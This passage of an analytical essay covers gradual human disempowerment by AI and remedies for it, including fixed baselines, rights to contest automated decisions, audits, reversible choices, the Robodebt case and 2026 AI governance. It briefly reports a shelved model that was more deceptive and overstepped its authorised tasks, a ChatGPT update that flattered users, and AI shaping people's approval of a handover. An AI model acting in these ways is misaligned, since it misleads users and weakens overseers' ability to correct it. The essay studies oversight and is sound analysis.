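Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved closer to this view on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts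 text. Models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word, so perplexity can rank models against each other but hardly shows how far people can still supervise them.

Institutions could decide one task at a time whether people should keep the final say. Evidence that machines decide better should come earlier for driving, where anyone can count the crashes, than for government, where people disagree about what counts as success. Going slowly doesn't guarantee careful decisions, though. A ministry that takes ten years to adopt a system may take longer to notice that it can't work without the system.

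### Approval after the fact

A supporter of giving AI the final say could suggest judging the handover later, by whether the people living under AI are glad it happened. This has some appeal, since most of us approve of some changes that our ancestors fought.

An AI that influences what people read and whom they talk to might win their approval whether or not it serves them well. Suppose that handing an AI the final say is equally likely to go well or badly, and that people approve in 95% of the cases where it goes well. If they form their opinions independently and approve in only 30% of the bad cases, their approval raises the chance that the handover went well from 50% to 76%. If the AI shapes their opinions so that they approve in 90% of the bad cases, their approval raises that chance to only 51%.

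People could come to approve of losing the final say without anyone intending it. In a scenario Davidson wrote to make gradual disempowerment as plausible as possible, people who profit from somewhat misaligned AI say they don't care what happens in 20 years, or that if an AI wants to make paperclips, it isn't their place to judge. They take warnings as an attack on their status. A survey in that world would find many people who approve of giving up control.

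One of the tests of valid acceptance described earlier is whether people could go back, and a permanent transfer of control fails it. Davidson's comparison with a ten-year-old shows why this test matters. Adults often approve of schooling they hated as children, and we take their approval seriously because they now run their own lives and are free to say the opposite. People would never gain that independence under a permanent transfer.

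Sincere, well-informed approval would still not satisfy someone who values self-government in itself. If a neighbour sells your house without asking and you end up preferring your new one, you may be grateful, but he had no right to sell it. A vote beforehand would meet this objection for the people who voted. Their grandchildren would inherit a permanent transfer of control without having voted on it, but they could end a revocable one.

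## Ways to notice, contest and reverse a loss of control

The right to reverse a decision does little good unless people notice that something has gone wrong, have a way to object, and can still manage without the machine. There are remedies for when any of these is missing, and most are older than AI. But meeting one condition well rarely makes up for failing another. In Australia, people noticed within months that a computer system was sending them demands for money they didn't owe, but the government took three years to stop it.

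### Baselines that stay fixed

The simplest way to correct for a moving reference point is to record present conditions and keep measuring them the same way. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell from 46% that year to 34% in 2018. Nobody could have recovered the 1972 figure later by asking older people what they used to think. But the survey doesn't explain the fall, and no institution had the job of responding to it.

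Few organisations keep records of their ability to control a machine. They could record how many errors human reviewers catch, how long a hospital can run without its software, or how often an appeal changes a decision. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on how many people use AI are a poor substitute, because a programmer who lets AI write all the code hasn't necessarily lost any power. The post suggests sending overseers cases they should flag and counting how many they miss. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The method works only for errors the testers have thought of. One commenter on the post added that an overseer may spot a problem and still do nothing for fear of liability.

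Reviews can drift too. Suppose an agency plants 100 errors a year and its reviewers catch 80 in the first year. The agency investigates only if they catch at least three fewer than the year before. If they catch two fewer each year, the agency never investigates, even though they are catching only 40 after 20 years. If the agency also investigated whenever they caught fewer than 75, it would do so in the fourth year. NASA's reviewers also used the previous result as their baseline when they asked whether the latest damage to the seals was much worse than the last.

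A fixed baseline can also become obsolete, and its replacement must not hide a decline. Before the US government changed its unemployment survey in 1994, it ran the new version alongside the old one for 18 months so that statisticians could separate the effects of the new method from changes in the economy.

The proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would track people's influence over society as a whole. 80,000 Hours reports that Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, are among those working on it. They want to turn vague claims about lost influence into questions precise enough for experts and skilled forecasters to assign probabilities to.

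David Duvenaud, who is less involved, described how hard this is. He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall might mean people had retreated into virtual worlds, but it might also mean medicine had improved. The share of income that goes to humans looks like a better measure, but he expects fights over who counts as human once money depends on the answer. Good conditions also prove little, since a turkey sees daily evidence of the farmer's goodwill until the farmer kills it. When he gave the interview in August 2025, the group was still working out what to ask, and it doesn't seem to have published an index since.

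An index of forecasts is workable. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes one that covers 153 questions about American democracy. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends a narrower test of whether an AI system reduces the number of people whose agreement a decision needs, or shapes which options reach them. This test seems more practical, because a single organisation could run it and compare the results with its own earlier ones.

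### Rights to object

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand a human review and contest the result.

Companies could argue that a score was only advice and that a person had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on its score. A European in Mary Louis's position could therefore probably challenge the scoring company as well as the landlord. In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency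 had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough.

These rights help only people who know that a machine was involved and have the time to object. The human review can also be a formality. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human review was little more than symbolic when Uber cut off drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud.

Independent auditors can find patterns that no single applicant would see, but the accuracy of their reports can depend heavily on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative across 473 factories. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In the other group, the researchers assigned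 auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

An audit law can also fail because hardly anyone does an audit. In 2023, New York City began requiring yearly bias audits from employers that use certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it.

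Kulveit and colleagues want to protect people's influence over whole institutions as well as single decisions. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on revenue from AI, and limits on what AI systems may own. They also propose faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates to negotiate for people when talks are too fast or complicated for them to follow. But a delegate's supplier controls how loyal it is, and Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people may get AI that is truly on their side only when they physically own it. Taxes and ownership limits would also put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals had none. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

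### Decisions that people can undo

David Collingridge advised planners to rely less on predicting a technology's effects and to prefer choices that they could cheaply reverse. In the best of these, a mistake shows up quickly and does little damage before somebody fixes it. He later listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including large units, long building times and heavy spending before the technology works.

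In the 1970s, public utilities in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors to meet a rise in demand that never came. Costs soared, they finished only one, and in 1983 they defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. If they had built smaller power stations one at a time, they could have stopped after the first bad forecast. A data centre is a large commitment like the reactors, but a company can replace one AI model with another fairly easily if it has kept its own data and people who understand the work. A choice that is easy to reverse in its first year may be hard to reverse by its tenth, so the advice to keep choices reversible becomes harder to follow over time.

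Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that society should treat the introduction of AI as an experiment. He names three causes of unintended effects:

- carelessness, which more careful design can reduce
- ignorance, where nobody could reasonably have known
- indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on choices and events still to come

The last two problems are worse in systems that keep learning after release, so good design isn't enough. Van de Poel doubts that engineers can solve this by giving machines a moral sense, because a more complex system would probably produce more surprises. He instead wants every such system to meet a few lasting requirements. People must be able to monitor how it changes, find out why it changed and return it to an earlier state, for example by restoring a stored version.

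In April 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, within days of releasing it. Van de Poel notes that this kind of step reverses the system but not its consequences. Restoring the old version could not undo anything users had already done on the withdrawn version's advice.

He also defends leaving people room to use a system in ways its designers didn't intend. Engineers usually try to remove that freedom, and he agrees with them about a chainsaw that won't run unless the user holds down a safety switch. But freedom of this kind lets users respond to surprises and lets later generations adapt a system to their own values. It also permits misuse, so he would decide case by case how much to allow.

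A whole city can run an experiment, as Stockholm did with a charge for driving into the centre. The trial began in January 2006 and was set to end on 31 July. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In September, after residents had lived with the charge and then without it again, a small majority voted to bring it back. Seven months was long enough to see the effect on traffic, which responds to a charge within weeks. A trial of that length would reveal little about a technology whose main harm is that people slowly forget how to do without it.

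An expiry date forces a decision even when nobody is campaigning for one, but legislators may renew a law out of habit. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Parliament renewed or replaced it repeatedly until a permanent law took over in 2001. An expiry date probably works better if renewal requires a comparison of the current situation with the original one and a tested plan for stopping.

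Aviation is the clearest example of compulsory manual practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, and since 2019 it has required simulator training in certain manually flown manoeuvres, such as recovery from a stall. Because the requirement applies to every airline, none loses business by paying for practice that its rivals skip. It is less certain how much practice people need. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved less than a third of full skill. The finding that airline pilots could still steer a Boeing 747 but had trouble navigating suggests that drills should cover planning and diagnosis as well as handling the controls.

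### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department used to check the income reported by people on benefits against tax records, and its staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. In 2015 the department began replacing this process with an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt. A public inquiry reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of its report.

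The software miscalculated income because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but it often averaged the total an employer had reported for the year across every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software would calculate an income of A$500 for every fortnight, treat that amount as undeclared income in the fortnights without work, and issue a demand for repayment.

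In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the warning. Ministers expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches.

Robodebt made it difficult to object to a debt. People had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% made contact. If someone didn't reply, the software averaged their income and could add a 10% penalty. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the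 heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that "no meaningful human intervention" took place in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

The online system opened fully in September 2016, and by the end of the year there was heavy public criticism. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that it was operating consistently with the law, and it carried on. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry show what followed:

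| Phase | Period | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Online Compliance Intervention | Before 2017 | 220,439 |
| Employment Income Confirmation | From early 2017 | 681,292 |
| Check and Update Past Income | From October 2018 | 247,459 |

About 81% of these reviews came after the public outcry. One reason is that officials had deceived the people meant to check them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one senior official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct but didn't refer either for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court.

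Another reason is that a successful complaint cancelled one debt but didn't change the method. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so hardly anyone else learned of his rulings. When Madeleine Masterton took the department to court in early 2019, it dropped her debt before a judge could rule on the scheme.

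Legal aid lawyers then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging.

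*Accountability and justice*, which made the case for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that about 381,000 of them repaid almost A$752 million. Other counts are higher, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of people affected at more than 500,000. Compensation took much longer than refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a further settlement, approved by a court in June 2026, brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion. In September, Parliament exempted the new payments from tax.

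Staff could resume the work, but only slowly. Many of them had presumably done it by hand a few years earlier, and from late 2019 the department required them to find more proof before raising a debt. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 57 years to repeat all the reviews in the table. The government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating them, which was quicker and fairer. Cancellation wouldn't work for a machine that paid pensions or ran a power grid, because somebody would have to take over the work the same day.

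The acceptance argument explains little of this, because the people who received the letters had a clear idea of what they had earned and objected at once. The process for contesting the letters failed, and it kept failing because the checks that should have escalated their objections depended on information from the department.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms, a body to audit such systems, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted 56 of its 57 recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since improved the budget process and departments' dealings with the Ombudsman. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed on automation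 itself, and that reviewers of some newer automated decisions can only send the case back for the system to decide again. If that is right, Australia has fixed the weaknesses that let officials deceive their overseers in 2015 and 2017 but has recreated the rule against overrides that defeated Louis.

### A simulation in which remedies only delay the loss

Robodebt lasted about four years, so people could still remember another way of working. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that a longer dependence would be irreversible. In this account, governments rush from one visible crisis to the next, hand more decisions to AI because people are slow, and lose the experts who could have taken the decisions back. The central equation is:

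next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people don't use their capacity)

Sahoo assumes that people who delegate completely and never practise lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, which leaves about 16% after ten years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and that ordinary remedies, such as registers of objections, only postpone this to between 25 and 35 years. With slower assumed rates of loss it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. Sahoo concludes that capacity will eventually pass this point, though the timing is uncertain.

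The equation guarantees that end point. It has no term for learning or recruitment, so capacity can never rise, whatever rates one chooses. The equation as printed therefore cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo's most ambitious reforms are supposed to lead to.

The rates are also poorly supported. Sahoo bases the 9% a year partly on studies that found people losing 5% to 15% of a skill each month, but even 5% a month compounds to 46% a year. A check against the US budget puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the share would be about 6%. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about how long any country has.

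Sahoo warns that a register of objections may lead people to trust a system more because they see that they can object, even if objections almost never succeed. The Ombudsman's 2017 finding had much the same effect, since it made the scheme look legal. Publishing how often objections succeed would make this kind of failure easier to see.

### What AI governance now provides

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors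 by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord could help people notice problems, since auditors may see things that outsiders can't. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did, a month before the minimum standards are due. The reported commitments give users and the public no way to contest what a company does. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who finds a breach can't force the company to correct it.

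OpenAI corrected a problem on its own. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

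This is close to what Collingridge recommended. The company found the fault before anyone depended on the model, when correcting it meant only delaying a product. But outsiders had no part in the decision and could not have overruled the company if it had gone ahead. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To know whether the safeguard still works, outsiders would need to see that each new model must meet the same written standard, not just improve on the last one.

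The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A written list of traits helps people notice a loss of control by giving them a fixed baseline, but Reason objects that this list would cover existing systems. A department answerable to Congress would also give the public somewhere to object, which the accord doesn't.

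The bill relies on preventing a loss of control rather than correcting one. Congress could repeal a ban that proved mistaken, though time and benefits would have been lost, whereas nobody knows whether people could undo creating a superintelligence. By Collingridge's reasoning, that favours the ban, unless a rival country goes ahead in the meantime, in which case the delay might be hard to reverse too. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, but either bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
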